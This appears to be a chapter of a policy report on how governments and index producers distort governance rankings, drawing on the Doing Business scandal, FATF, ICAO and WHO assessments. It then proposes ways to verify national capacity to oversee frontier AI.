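Laws, expert opinions and official records can all mislead if someone has a reason to distort them. Gaming means raising a score without improving the quality it stands for. A government can do this without lying, for example by passing the one law that a questionnaire covers and truthfully reporting it. Index producers can also distort scores, and Doing Business is a well-documented case of both problems.

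### Five kinds of distortion

| Distortion | What happens | How it shows up in data |
|---|---|---|
| Legislating to the questionnaire | A government changes the exact rule that the index counts | Scores for texts jump shortly before the cutoff date, while uncounted rules and records of activity stay the same |
| Showcase bodies | A government opens an office mainly to be seen to have one | The office exists, but has few staff and no completed cases |
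| Selective self-reporting | Officials supply only favourable evidence, or tell local experts what to answer | Official answers are better than independent ones, or the experts agree suspiciously well |
| Lobbying over method | A government asks the producer to change the questions or weights | The country's rank rises under the new method but not under the old one |
| Pressure or conflicts of interest within the producer | Managers or staff alter the data | Late edits help or harm one country, often on questions that require judgement |

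Doing Business prompted examples of most of these. In 2016 an Indonesian minister said that a regulation "was made to respond to a survey by the World Bank". In an outside review quoted by NDTV, Bank staff named several countries where they believed officials had told local experts how to respond.

Each sign can have an innocent explanation. Peru's late AI decree, for example, may have had nothing to do with the Global Index's cutoff, because legislatures and ministries publish laws all year. An assessor should treat a sign as a reason to look for records of activity.

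### When a change of weights changes spending

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied employers who want several tasks done but can measure only some of them well. Strong rewards for the measurable tasks draw effort away from the others, so weaker rewards can produce better work. A government that wants to rise in an AI index similarly shifts money toward the things the index measures well and away from the rest.

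Suppose a government has $10 million a year for AI oversight and cares only about its score. Each million it spends on documents adds 25 points to the documents part of the index, up to a maximum of 100. Each million it spends on testing models adds 10 points to the testing part. If documents have a weight of w, then:

score = w × documents + (1 − w) × testing

Each million dollars spent on documents adds 25w points to the overall score, where w is the weight on documents, and each million spent on testing adds 10(1 − w). The two are equal when w is 2/7, or about 29 percent. Below that weight, the government spends all $10 million on testing. Above it, the government spends $4 million to get full marks for documents and the remaining $6 million on testing.

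| Weight of documents | What the index counts as testing | Spent on documents | Spent on a showcase office | Spent on real testing | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Completed tests | $4 million | 0 | $6 million | 80 |
| 70% | Completed tests | $4 million | 0 | $6 million | 88 |
| 20% | Completed tests | 0 | 0 | $10 million | 80 |
| 20% | Staff lists and workshops | $4 million | $2.5 million | At most $3.5 million | 100 |

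Raising the weight of documents from 50 to 70 percent inflates the score without changing how the government spends its money. Lowering the weight to 20 percent leads the government to move $4 million into testing, but the overall score is still 80, so a reader who saw only that number would miss the improvement.

In the last row, the index accepts staff lists and workshops as evidence of testing. A showcase office earns 40 points on the testing part for every million dollars spent, so full marks cost $2.5 million. The government reaches 100 and has $3.5 million left to spend on anything without affecting its score. The weights that produced the most testing in the third row now produce the least, so a designer who cannot tell real tests from imitations should not expect new weights to help.

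Real governments would not switch so sharply at 29 percent. Testers need some legal powers, so spending nothing on documents would be a mistake, and many ministers want working oversight for its own sake.

### How the Doing Business ranking changed reforms

*The Power of Ranking* (Doshi, Kelley and Simmons, 2019) tested whether governments responded to the World Bank's Doing Business ranking. By 2015 more than 50 countries had committees that used its indicators to plan reforms. Between 2007 and 2014 these countries averaged 2.7 reforms a year and rose 11 places, while the others averaged 1.2 reforms a year and fell 13 places. Countries with committees also gained about 1.03 places per reform, compared with 0.55 for the rest, which suggests that they chose the reforms that would raise their rank most. But governments that set up committees were probably already keener to rise, and because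 the founding dates are unknown, some committees may have come after the rise.

A second test used four measures of how hard it is to start a business. The Bank had published these for several years before it first ranked every country in 2006. All four improved more after 2006. When Doshi and colleagues allowed for a steady trend over time, only the number of procedures and the cost still showed breaks, of roughly 2 and 5 percent respectively, and the statistical evidence for them was weak. The Bank had introduced its ratings gradually, which would make even a real effect hard to detect.

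The third test was an experiment with 150 investment professionals in the United States. All read the same four economic facts about an unnamed emerging economy. One group was also told that the country ranked 30th in Doing Business, another that it ranked 130th, and a third was given no rank. Those told it ranked 130th were less likely to recommend investing than either of the other groups, by about one point on a seven-point scale. A rank of 30 did no better than no rank. The experiment measured what investors said they would do rather than what they did, but it suggests that governments have reason to fear a bad rank.

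### India, Chile and changes of method

India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, set a target of 50th place, then raised it to 30th. Doshi and colleagues report that a government department drew up 46 proposals that followed the Bank's sub-indicators almost exactly. In the 2018 edition India rose from 130th to 100th, and Modi presented the rise as proof of reform.

The Center for Global Development's *A Change in World Bank Methodology (Not Reform) Explains India's Rise* (2018) recalculated the ranks with a consistent method and found that India rose only five places. Many countries had similar scores, so a small change in score could move a country many places in the ranking.

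The World Bank's *Wrong criticisms of Doing Business* replied that India had carried out eight reforms in a year, which only two other countries had matched, and that the Bank had consulted widely before changing its method. In a rejoinder, the Center for Global Development accepted that India had made real reforms but stood by its main criticism. According to Scroll.in, the Bank's own revised data put India's 2017 rank at 123rd instead of 130th, which would cut its rise from 30 places to 23.

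Both sides can be right, since a government can reform its laws even if its new rank is mostly due to other causes. The Bank had discouraged comparisons across a change of method, but it wrote in its own headline that India "jumps".

Chile's rank in the World Bank's Doing Business index moved a great deal although the relevant laws hardly changed. It fell under the socialist president Michelle Bachelet, rose under her conservative successor and fell again when she returned to office. In January 2018 the Bank's chief economist, Paul Romer, apologised to Chile in an interview with the *Wall Street Journal*, suggested that there had been political manipulation and said that he no longer trusted the process behind the index. He withdrew the suggestion of manipulation within days and soon resigned.

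Sandefur and Wadhwa's *Chart of the Week #3* tested his complaint by ranking the same countries on the same indicators from 2006 to 2018, and Chile's rise and fall in the rankings disappeared. They thought a plot against Bachelet was unlikely, but argued that the Bank's staff must have known roughly how new measures would affect countries' scores and would surely have reconsidered a method that put Chile first. A producer can therefore bias an index without targeting anyone, by keeping the changes that give plausible results and revising the rest.

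### How Bank staff altered the data

Investigators later found that Bank staff had deliberately altered other countries' data. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed 80,000 documents and interviewed more than three dozen current and former employees. *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021) describes what happened to China's rank in October 2017, while the Bank was asking its member countries for more capital.

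The final draft ranked China 85th, down from 78th the year before. Aides to the Bank's president asked what would happen if the team included Hong Kong's data, which would have lifted China to 70th. The chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva, ruled that out for political reasons. The team then considered using the better of Beijing's and Shanghai's results, but that would have raised other countries too. A few team leaders then changed three data points, which added nearly one point to China's score and returned it to 78th.

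One of the three was a question about a law on secured loans. A team leader told the investigators that the question was ideal for the purpose, because experts disagreed about the law's effect and no other country had a similar one. An AI index will contain many such questions, for example whether an institute is independent.

Machen and colleagues concluded that Georgieva and an adviser, Simeon Djankov, had pressed for the changes. Djankov denied revising the report, and Georgieva denied asking him to get involved. The investigators found no proof that the World Bank's president had ordered improper changes, and they did not accuse Chinese officials of misconduct.

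For the 2020 edition, staff raised Saudi Arabia's score so that the country would replace Jordan as the most improved. They also withheld credit for three reforms in Azerbaijan, although the team had confirmed the data. Djankov, who by then supervised the team, told the investigators that he distrusted Azerbaijan's government and thought the omission was correct. He also brought forward a change of method after learning that it would lower Azerbaijan's score.

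The World Bank's *Data Integrity in Production Process of the Doing Business Report Assurance Review* says that the data already went through three layers of review before going to senior managers and the wider Bank. These checks could catch an analyst's mistake, but they gave little protection against manipulation by managers. The Financial Express' *External review unearths deeper rot in World Bank Doing Business rankings* reports that, according to an internal audit, management had pressured nine of 15 staff to manipulate data.

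In December 2020 the World Bank published corrections to Doing Business for four countries and still planned another edition (World Bank, 2020). It closed Doing Business on 16 September 2021, calling trust in its research "vital" (World Bank, 2021). Romer did not repeat his claim of political bias, but in *Recent Timeline for the Doing Business Scandal* he wrote that these events had proved him right to worry about how easily someone could manipulate the ranks.

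### Whether the reforms were useful

Defenders of the World Bank's Doing Business ranking point out that it led governments to remove rules that had little purpose. *The Development Effectiveness of the Use of Doing Business Indicators*, by the Bank's own Independent Evaluation Group, counts 2,960 positive reforms in 184 economies between the 2010 and 2020 editions. In the data that Doshi and colleagues used, the share of countries where an entrepreneur could start a company in about a week rose from less than 5 percent in 2002 to nearly a quarter by 2014.

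These figures are fairly good evidence that laws changed, and the ranking probably contributed to those changes. They are weaker evidence that companies benefited, because official waiting times were a poor guide to how long companies actually waited. *Doing Business* (Alfaro, Auerbach and colleagues, 2021), an outside review that the Bank commissioned, examined the research behind the indicators. Most of the studies found that countries with better scores also had better outcomes, but only one tested whether outcomes improved when a country's score did. The review also cites two Bank economists who found that, in most cases, a decade of simpler registration had produced at most a modest increase in the number of formal companies.

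Alfaro and colleagues add that some governments pursued constructive reforms, while others made minor technical changes to move up the rankings or rejected sound advice from the Bank's experts because it conflicted with the index. The Independent Evaluation Group accepted that rankings strongly motivate governments, but recommended that Bank projects avoid using such indicators as explicit reform objectives.

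### AI ranks as political targets

Like Uzbekistan, Saudi Arabia has an official target for its AI rank. Levy Yeyati reports that its 2024 data and AI strategy aims for the top 15 countries in AI. He also says that the United Arab Emirates set up its high-profile AI ministries partly to rise in innovation rankings.

Other governments publicise a rise after it happens. Kazakhstan's AI ministry publicised the country's rise from 76th to 60th in the Oxford Insights index and credited stronger institutions, better infrastructure and wider use of AI in public services, according to The Diplomatic Insight's *Kazakhstan Emerges as Central Asia's Leader in AI Readiness*. Egypt's communications minister likewise credited government policy for a rise of 14 places, although the country's overall score increased by only 1.9 points, according to Middle East AI News. Oxford Insights changed its method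 between the two editions, so neither rise is reliable evidence of progress.

These examples show that ministers watch the ranks and want credit for them, but not that anyone gamed the index. Kazakhstan, for instance, scored best on public sector adoption and has also launched a supercomputer. To detect gaming, a researcher would need to check dated records of each government's reforms and spending to see whether the items the index counts grew faster than similar items it leaves out.

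A government can also follow an index honestly and still neglect oversight. Erkkilä (2023), in *Global indicators and AI policy*, found that many of the data and concepts in AI rankings come from older rankings of competitiveness, innovation and talent. He argues that AI rankings present AI policy as a race for skilled people and leave out alternatives such as regulation. A minister who spends the budget on raising the country's score in such an index may strengthen its AI industry without gaining any staff who can test the industry's models.

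### Producers who advise the governments they rank

The World Bank sold advice to governments that wanted to improve their Doing Business results. Machen and colleagues describe two conflicts of interest. The Bank earned revenue from the advice, and it wanted higher ranks as proof that the advice had worked. In January 2019 Djankov gave a speech in Saudi Arabia, a large client, predicting that the Bank's help would bring significant gains. Advisers also lobbied the Doing Business team on behalf of the countries they worked with. The Bank barred team members from scoring a country on indicators they had advised it on, but several employees said such conflicts were unavoidable.

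AI indices have similar arrangements. Oxford Insights, a consultancy, both advises governments and ranks them. The OECD scores the member countries that fund and govern it. These ties are not evidence that either has altered a score, and advisers may understand a country better than researchers who know it only from documents. But readers cannot judge the risk of bias unless the producer lists its government clients and funders beside the scores, with the dates and subjects of any paid work.

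### Countermeasures and their costs

Rotating questions makes it harder for governments to tailor laws to the questionnaire. If an index draws 20 questions each year from a published list of 60, a government that has prepared for only 20 of the 60 can expect about seven of them to come up. Rotation also makes scores change partly by luck, so the index needs a core of questions that stay the same. Keeping the questions secret until publication would make preparation harder still, but ministers could not work towards requirements they had not seen, and governments with contacts at the producer might learn the questions early.

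An AI index cannot keep the same method for long, because models and their risks change quickly. To avoid the kind of confusion that changes in method caused over India and Chile, its producer can announce each change an edition ahead, then score one year by both methods. In 2014, for example, India scored 81.25 for access to credit under the old Doing Business method and 65 under the new one, so the Center for Global Development multiplied India's later credit scores by 1.25 to make them comparable with the earlier ones. The producer has to pay to collect both sets of data for the overlapping year.

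Publishing the raw data lets outsiders find mistakes. The Center for Global Development published its own files on India, and a reader used them to find a coding error that had put India's rise at seven places instead of five. Alfaro and colleagues recommend releasing each expert's answers without names. That would be risky for frontier AI, because a country may have only two or three qualified experts, and officials could guess who had criticised them. In such cases, an outside auditor could see the individual answers while the public saw only a summary.

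An auditor should also receive a log of every change that staff make after the data close, showing who made each change and why. The auditor may still struggle to tell an honest judgement from a favour, as with China's law on secured loans. Machen and colleagues suggest keeping the ranks within the team until the report is final. The producer can still send each government its own answers, without scores, and ask it to correct factual errors. Audits cost money, and an auditor whom the producer hires and can dismiss is not fully independent.

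Banning index producers from selling advice to governments removes the most direct conflict of interest, but a small producer may need that income to publish the index. It would then have to seek funding from a foundation or a group of donors, who could have interests of their own. Governments would also lose advice from people who know the indicators well, although producers could still publish free guidance for all countries at the same time.

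Alfaro and colleagues also recommended publishing the indicators without an overall score or ranking. The Bank's managers had rejected the same proposal in 2013 because rankings attract attention and encourage competition. Dropping them would sacrifice some of both, but a weaker incentive is probably better for AI oversight, at least until assessors can reliably distinguish an office that tests models from one that only appears to.

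## Checking whether rules are carried out

Assessors in other fields have long had to tell whether an office does its work or only appears to, and they have developed several ways to check. Officials from other governments can review a country's results, auditors can inspect its regulator, and an international body can evaluate the regulator's performance. Researchers can also give a government a small task and see whether it gets done.

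| Procedure | Who does it | What they examine | How they rate it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | Experts from other governments | Laws, then evidence of results | Four grades for each rule and each outcome | The grades are judgements by governments that expect a review themselves |
| On-site audit | Trained auditors | The regulator's laws, staff and work | Percentage of satisfactory answers | A good score for laws can hide poor inspection |
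| Performance evaluation | An international agency | How the regulator carries out each function | A maturity level, then a listing | Regulators volunteer, and a listing can go out of date |
| Direct trial | Independent researchers | The response to a real task | Share completed and time taken | The task may have little to do with the capacity of interest |

### Peer review of laws and outcomes

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. Its effectiveness assessments rate whether a system achieves its purpose separately from whether its rules are in place. Reviewers grade a country's laws and powers against 40 Recommendations, then grade how far it achieves 11 outcomes. Both scales have four grades, and the top two count as a pass. For example, Recommendation 24 covers disclosure of a company's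 beneficial owner, the person who really owns or controls it. The corresponding outcome is that authorities can get this information without obstacles and that criminals cannot misuse companies.

FATF requires the government to show that its measures work. According to FATF's *More about mutual evaluations*, the government sends evidence before the assessors visit, then comments on their draft and meets them to discuss it. Independent reviewers also read the draft, but the assessors alone decide which ratings to propose to a plenary meeting of FATF's members. An assessor of AI governance could also put the burden of proof on the government. A government that says it can delay a dangerous release would then have to produce a case file or run an exercise.

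FATF (2022) combined the results of 120 evaluations.

| Group | Recommendations passed, on average | Outcomes passed, on average |
|---|---|---|
| FATF members | 85% | 43% |
| Members of FATF's regional bodies only | 73% | 14% |
| All 120 jurisdictions | 76% | 21% |

In summarizing these results, FATF said that 76 percent of countries had satisfactorily implemented the Recommendations, but the figure is an average share of ratings, not a share of countries. Lewis (2022), a former executive secretary of FATF, called the presentation "creative spin" in *Everything you need to know about the outcomes from a busy week*. Only the Cayman Islands, Macau, Malta and Uruguay had passed all 40 Recommendations. Malta was on FATF's "grey list" of countries under increased monitoring at the time, so passing every rule did not mean that FATF was satisfied with a country's system.

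The gap between rules and outcomes is real but somewhat exaggerated. FATF updated the ratings for rules whenever a country improved after its evaluation, but took the outcome ratings from the original reports. On the Recommendation about assessing risks, these updates raised the share of countries that passed from about half to 75 percent. This difference in timing probably can't explain the largest gaps, such as the one on company ownership, where 52 percent of jurisdictions had adequate laws but only 9 percent achieved the outcome.

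The separate outcome ratings also limit what a government can gain from a last-minute document. In nearly two-thirds of a sample of 59 evaluations, the country had completed its assessment of money-laundering risks in the year before the evaluators' visit. FATF found that these governments often had no time to act on the assessment, which lowered their effectiveness ratings.

### What the newest round has found

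FATF has since begun a new round of evaluations with a revised method. It will review each country every six years instead of about every ten. Assessors now rate the supervision of banks separately from that of lawyers, estate agents and other non-financial businesses. They also concentrate on the largest risks, because governments could previously earn credit in low-risk areas where convictions are easier to get. Each country receives a list of specific actions to complete by a deadline. Malaysia, for instance, has three years to complete its list, which includes a sustained increase in prosecutions and convictions, according to FATF's *Malaysia's measures to counter money laundering, terrorist financing and proliferation financing* (2025).

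The table below shows the number of passes for the first seven countries in the ratings that FATF (2026) published in May. The US figures come from *FATF US evaluation 2026* (Pycraft, 2026), a commentary on the evaluation that FATF released on 1 December.

| Country | Recommendations passed, of 40 | Outcomes passed, of 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | 40 | 6 |
| Austria | 39 | 3 |
| Latvia | 39 | 10 |
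| Singapore | 38 | 7 |
| Italy | 36 | 8 |
| Serbia | 36 | 7 |
| Belgium | 33 | 2 |
| United States | 30 | 9 |

Austria and Latvia have the same number of passes for their rules, but Latvia achieves more than three times as many outcomes. The United States has the weakest rules of the eight countries and the second-best outcomes. The correlation between rules and outcomes is −0.04, so ranking these countries by their laws would have been almost useless for predicting their results. Eight countries are too few to establish a general pattern.

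The first seven countries passed 56 percent of their outcomes, compared with 21 percent in the earlier round. The method has changed, and the 120 jurisdictions in the earlier round included many more poor countries, so the increase does not show that countries worldwide have improved.

### Whether the outcomes are really outcomes

Pol (2018) argues in *Anti-money laundering effectiveness* that FATF labels outputs and activities as "outcomes". Several of FATF's 11 outcomes fit this criticism. One measures whether the authorities investigate and prosecute money laundering, which is an activity. A country could prosecute more launderers every year without reducing the crime that produces the money. This problem matters less for a measure of oversight capacity than for FATF, because such a measure should count completed tests and orders. But the label should be accurate, or readers will take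 a high score as proof that the country is safer.

The ratings also depend heavily on judgement. A country passes on an outcome if it achieves it "to a large extent" and fails if it achieves it "to some extent", so two teams could easily disagree about a case in between. An AI index could find out which review teams are strict by first asking them all to rate the same few imaginary countries, as V-Dem does with its experts.

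Peers may also go easy on one another. *It's Time to Reform and Refocus the Financial Action Task Force*, from the British security think tank RUSI, criticised FATF's mostly rich members for censuring countries outside the group but none of their own in that round until they put Iceland on the watchlist. It also described the assessments as increasingly politicised. Peer review of AI oversight would have a smaller pool of reviewers, because few governments employ people who have tested a frontier model. Those governments often work together and may not want to embarrass a partner, so at least one reviewer on each team should come from outside government.

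### Auditing a regulator on site

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, uses its own auditors instead of peers. Its *Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme (USOAP)* examines a state's capability to oversee aviation safety. The programme is a close model for an AI oversight index because it audits regulators rather than airlines.

Auditors work through a standard list of questions, ask the regulator for evidence on each, and mark the answer satisfactory or not. The result is a percentage that ICAO calls effective implementation:

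effective implementation = satisfactory answers ÷ applicable questions × 100

The questions cover eight "critical elements" of oversight. Two concern laws and regulations, one concerns how the state's aviation authorities are organised, and two concern qualified staff and their technical guidance. The remaining three concern what the authorities do, namely licensing, surveillance and resolving safety problems.

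A single percentage can hide where a state is weak. Suppose an audit has 100 questions, 60 about laws, organisation and resources and 40 about activity. A state that passed the first 60 and failed the rest would score 60 percent. So would a state that passed 24 of the first 60 and 36 of the 40 on activity, although its inspectors would be doing far more work. ICAO's *Indicator Catalogue 1.001* describes the score as both a measure of oversight capability and an indication of compliance with ICAO's provisions, and this example shows why the two can differ. ICAO also publishes each state's results by category, so readers can see some of the difference between such states.

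ICAO can also raise a "significant safety concern" about a state. According to ICAO's *Safety Audit Results*, this means that the state's oversight is insufficient, not necessarily that a particular airline or aircraft is unsafe. The warning keeps a good average score from hiding a dangerous failure. An AI index could attach a similar warning to any country where no authority can order a model withdrawn, whatever the country's overall score.

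### Whether audit scores track accidents

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) has reported that effective implementation "was shown to correlate with accident rates", according to the Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit organisation that quotes the report. ICAO's audit programme had covered 93 percent of member states by the end of 2010, so the finding does not depend on a few countries that volunteered.

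The finding still needs caution, because it comes from the organisation that runs the audits. A correlation between countries also doesn't show that oversight prevented the accidents. Rich countries tend to have better-funded regulators, but they also have newer aircraft and better airports, which would lower their accident rates even if the regulators did nothing.

Accidents are also too rare to test a single country's score. The Flight Safety Foundation puts the 2012 rates at 2.7 accidents per million departures in Asia, 2.8 in Northern America and zero in Oceania. At a rate of 2.7, a state with 100,000 departures a year would expect one accident roughly every four years, and about three years in four would have none, however good or bad its regulator was. Researchers therefore have to pool data from many countries and years, and they will have to do the same for serious AI incidents.

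Good audits need specialists. ICAO (2025) lists between 14 and 29 auditors in each of six technical areas, including accident investigation and air navigation, and some auditors cover more than one area. AI has no comparable group of independent experts, so an AI audit programme would have to train its own staff or accept reviewers with conflicts of interest and disclose those conflicts.

### Maturity levels and a further test for medicines regulators

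The World Health Organization (WHO) assesses medicines regulators in two stages. The first uses its Global Benchmarking Tool, which has about 300 indicators in nine categories, including clinical trials, laboratory testing and market surveillance, according to the Gates Foundation, which supported its development. The tool places a regulator at one of four maturity levels, which WHO (2019) describes in a few words each, and gives separate results for medicines and vaccines.

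| Level | WHO's description | What an AI testing office might look like |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No formal approach | Officials hold occasional meetings with developers |
| 2 | Reactive approach | The office tests a model after an incident |
| 3 | Stable formal system | The office tests every new frontier model by a written method |
| 4 | Emphasis on continual improvement | The office checks which risks its tests missed and revises them |

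Level 3 is the minimum for adequate local oversight, but a regulator must become a WHO-Listed Authority before other countries can rely on its decisions. According to Devex's *WHO's new listed authority scheme and its benefits*, only a country at level 3 or above can apply, and it must then undergo a performance evaluation. WHO's 272-page *Manual for the performance evaluation of regulatory authorities* sets out a procedure for each regulatory function.

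WHO (2025) lists each regulator only for the scope it requested and passed. AI testing offices could benefit from being listed the same way, by subject. An office might be excellent at testing whether a model can attack computer networks but have nobody who understands biological weapons, and other governments could use the listing to see which of its findings to trust.

The listing replaced an older status, "stringent regulatory authority". Health Policy Watch's *WHO Benchmarking Tool Made "More Transparent" In Evaluating Regulatory Authorities* describes that status as covering members, observers and associates of an international body that harmonises technical requirements for medicines. WHO now judges regulators by demonstrated performance instead of affiliation. An AI index that gives points for belonging to a network of safety institutes could make the same change by scoring what each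 member has tested.

Regulators volunteer for the evaluation, so those that expect to fail can stay away. Citeline's *First Three Medicine Regulators Gain ‘WHO-Listed Authority’ Status* names the regulators of Singapore, South Korea and Switzerland as the first to succeed. A regulator may be missing from the list because it failed, never applied or is still waiting, and an index should distinguish between these cases.

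A regulator can also stay listed after its performance declines. RAPS's *WHO drafts policy on designating regulators* reports that, under the draft policy, a listing would normally be valid for at least five years unless something changed for the worse. A one-year limit would be safer for an AI institute.

For medical devices, WHO now allows a transitional listing before the evaluations for full listing. Eglovitch (2026), in *WHO announces first global list of medical device regulators*, reports that 12 regulators became eligible for this status in July and may become fully listed authorities after evaluations. This is practical when other countries need a regulator to rely on immediately, but an index should record the status as provisional.

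### Letters to addresses that do not exist

Reviews, audits and evaluations all give the government time to prepare. Chong, La Porta and colleagues avoided this in *Letter Grading Government Efficiency* (2014) by testing governments without their knowledge. They posted ten letters to each of 159 countries, two to each of five large cities. Each letter was addressed to an invented business at an invented street address and carried a return address in the United States. All 159 countries had accepted an international postal convention that requires them to return undeliverable letters.

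After a year, the economists had received 59 percent of the letters, and only 35 percent had arrived within 90 days. They got every letter back from 21 countries, including Canada, Germany and Japan, but also Uruguay and Algeria. They got none back from 16 countries, including Russia and Cambodia. Since the legal duty was the same everywhere, the differences could only come from what the postal services did.

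The experiment cost little more than the postage on 1,590 letters and did not rely on expert opinion or official reports. But its estimates for single countries are rough. If six of a country's ten letters came back, the share its postal service would return in the long run could plausibly be anywhere from 31 to 83 percent. The task was also very simple. Returning a letter takes the organisation and honest routine work that any government office needs, but a country with a superb postal service may have nobody who can examine a frontier model.

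In a trial closer to AI oversight, researchers would send a realistic but false incident report to each country's reporting channel. They would record whether anyone replied, how long the reply took, and whether the person replying asked a question that only a competent investigator would ask. False reports waste investigators' time and could delay a response to a real emergency, so the researchers would have to tell one senior official in advance, send only a few reports, and reveal the test as soon as they received a reply.

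### Tracing American federal duties one by one

Researchers have already used some of these methods on AI rules. In *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (2023), Lawrence, Cui and Ho at Stanford University went line by line through two American executive orders on AI and the AI in Government Act. They listed 45 requirements and searched for public evidence that the responsible agency had met each one.

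Fewer than 40 percent of the 45 U.S. requirements, or 17 at most, could be verified as carried out. An index that counted legal texts would have recorded three binding instruments and given the United States full marks for them.

They also checked whether up to 220 federal agencies had published the required inventories of how they used AI. Nearly half had not, including some that demonstrably used machine learning. Their earlier white paper, *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy* (2022), looked at a duty that bears more directly on oversight. Agencies with regulatory powers had to publish plans that identified their authority over AI, and 88 percent of those examined had not. Some may not have known which powers they could use.

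Agencies may have completed some tasks without publishing anything, so the 40 percent is best read as a minimum. But several tasks required agencies to publish something, and for these, a thorough search that finds nothing is strong evidence of failure. An assessor should report these tasks separately from the rest.

### New York's law on hiring algorithms

New York City's Local Law 144 let researchers test both companies' compliance and the government's enforcement. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools to select staff have had to commission a yearly independent audit for race and sex bias, publish the results and notify applicants.

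For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators looked for employers' audit reports and notices as a job applicant would. They checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 (about 5 percent) and notices from 13 (about 3 percent).

The law applies only to tools that play a large enough part in the decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs qualifies, so these figures do not show that 95 percent of the employers broke it. If 300 of the 391 used a tool that the law covers, the 18 reports mean a compliance rate of 6 percent; if only 20 did, the rate is 90 percent. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no report cannot tell a violation from an exemption.

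The published audits may also overrepresent good results. Nearly all of them reported ratios above 0.8, a common rule-of-thumb threshold in discrimination cases. The ratio is the rate at which a tool selects members of one group, divided by the rate for the group with the highest selection rate. An employer with a lower ratio has a reason to decide that the law does not cover its tool, and therefore not to publish its audit.

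The New York State Comptroller later examined the city department that enforces the law. *Enforcement of Local Law 144*, published in December 2025, reports that the department had received only two complaints about these tools in two years. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. When the Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies, they found at least 17 potential cases.

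That comparison is probably the most useful test in either study. The department could truthfully have reported to an index that it had an enforcement office, a complaints procedure and a completed review of 32 companies. Only repeating the review could show how little it had caught. The auditors also made test calls to the city's information line, and three-quarters of the calls about hiring tools went to the wrong place. The low number of complaints was therefore poor evidence that applicants had nothing to complain about.

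### Naming authorities under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act gave each of the 27 member states until 2 August 2025 to name at least one market surveillance authority, which checks AI products already on sale, and at least one notifying authority, which oversees the organisations that certify products. This requirement is easy to check because it has a deadline, a responsible government and a visible result.

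Most members missed the deadline. Italy named its authorities in a law of September 2025, several weeks late, while Germany's cabinet approved its bill only in February 2026. Neither delay shows that the government can't supervise AI. Germany had chosen its Federal Network Agency long before the bill went to parliament, so the agency could recruit and prepare in the meantime.

Counts of compliant members can differ even when everyone has the same facts. One count may include a member once a ministry has announced its choice of authority, another once the government has introduced a bill, and another only once parliament has passed the law that gives the authority its powers. Counting announcements will give a higher total than counting laws. Any count should state which step it uses. It should also give the date of the last check, because members have continued to name authorities since the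 deadline.

Designating an authority proves only that the body exists. The Act also requires member states to give their authorities adequate money and expert staff, and to report on these resources to the European Commission every two years. An assessor could learn more from those reports than from a list of designated authorities, particularly if an existing telecommunications or data protection regulator received the new duties without new staff. The assessor would need to check the Commission's powers over general-purpose models separately.

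### A procedure for AI oversight

The studies of American and New York rules suggest a procedure that an index could use in any country. The assessor lists every duty in the country's AI rules, along with who must perform it and by when. A single law may contain dozens of duties. The assessor flags any duty that lacks a named official or a deadline, because nobody can be shown to have missed it, and then looks for proof that each duty was performed. The table shows a possible record for an invented country.

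| Duty | Who must act, and by when | Proof sought | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue rules for reporting incidents | Ministry, by 1 March | Official gazette | Issued on 10 April |
| Hire ten investigators | AI office, by 1 June | Payroll records | Six in post |
| Answer each report within three days | AI office, continuously | Case log and a sample of 20 cases | 14 of 20 answered on time |
| Inspect every frontier developer | AI office, by 31 December | Inspection reports | None found |

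This government has met none of its four duties in full and on time, so its implementation rate could be given as 0 percent. The rate is 25 percent if the one duty it met late counts, and 75 percent if the three duties on which it has done at least some work count. A newspaper could report any of these figures, so the index should publish the underlying findings and define any rate it uses.

The assessor must gather some of the evidence directly. In the invented country, the office's log might show that it answered every report on time. The assessor should choose a sample of reports, since the office would naturally offer its best cases, and check the original messages. If 14 of 20 replies were on time and the office handled a large number of reports, the true share probably lies between 48 and 85 percent. That is enough to reject the office's claim, but not to rank the country against one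 that scored 15 out of 20. Where an institute has tested only a few frontier models, the assessor can examine all the tests. The assessor should also repeat some of the work where possible, as the Comptroller's auditors did.

Secrecy will block some of these checks. An assessor with a security clearance could inspect the records and publish only whether they support the government's account. Where this is impossible, assessors should record the finding as unknown.

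Every compliance rate also needs its denominator, the number of cases to which the duty applied. The American ownership rules that FATF reviewed were originally intended to make some 32 million companies report their owners. Pycraft reports that the government narrowed the duty to foreign companies, of which FATF's assessors expected about 11,667 to report each year. If all of them complied, the rate would be 100 percent, but the rule would reach about one company for every 2,700 in the original plan. The reach of an AI law that covers only models above a certain size can shrink in the same way if legislators raise the threshold or developers learn to build dangerous models below it.

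A government can also achieve a high implementation rate by giving itself few or easy duties. A country whose only AI duty is to publish a strategy can easily reach 100 percent, while one that requires its officials to inspect every frontier developer may reach only 60 percent but learn far more about the models. The index should therefore list each country's duties beside its rate.

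## Indicators of a state's ability to examine frontier AI

A duty to inspect frontier developers achieves little if the inspectors can't run a test or see each model only when the public does. Thirteen indicators can show how far a state has overcome these obstacles to the first two oversight tasks, which are obtaining access and judging risk independently. Each indicator needs an exact definition, a source, and a check against the easiest way to fake it.

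Several of these indicators depend on what counts as a frontier release. A workable definition is the first time a developer lets anyone outside the company and its contractors use a model that is then among the most capable in the world. Counting only public launches would miss some of the most dangerous models, such as Anthropic's Mythos models, which are unusually good at hacking and are limited to approved organisations. Someone independent of the governments in the index should keep a dated list of releases.

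### Which office to count

| State | Main testing body | What an assessor has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute, in central government | How many staff test models rather than write policy |
| United States | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the standards agency NIST | How to count testers in the intelligence and security agencies |
| European Union | AI Office, in the European Commission | How many staff evaluate models rather than do the office's other work |
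| China | China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of universities, laboratories and state institutes | Which members test models for the government |
| Japan | AI Safety Institute, in the Information-technology Promotion Agency | Whether the agency's other security staff take part in tests |
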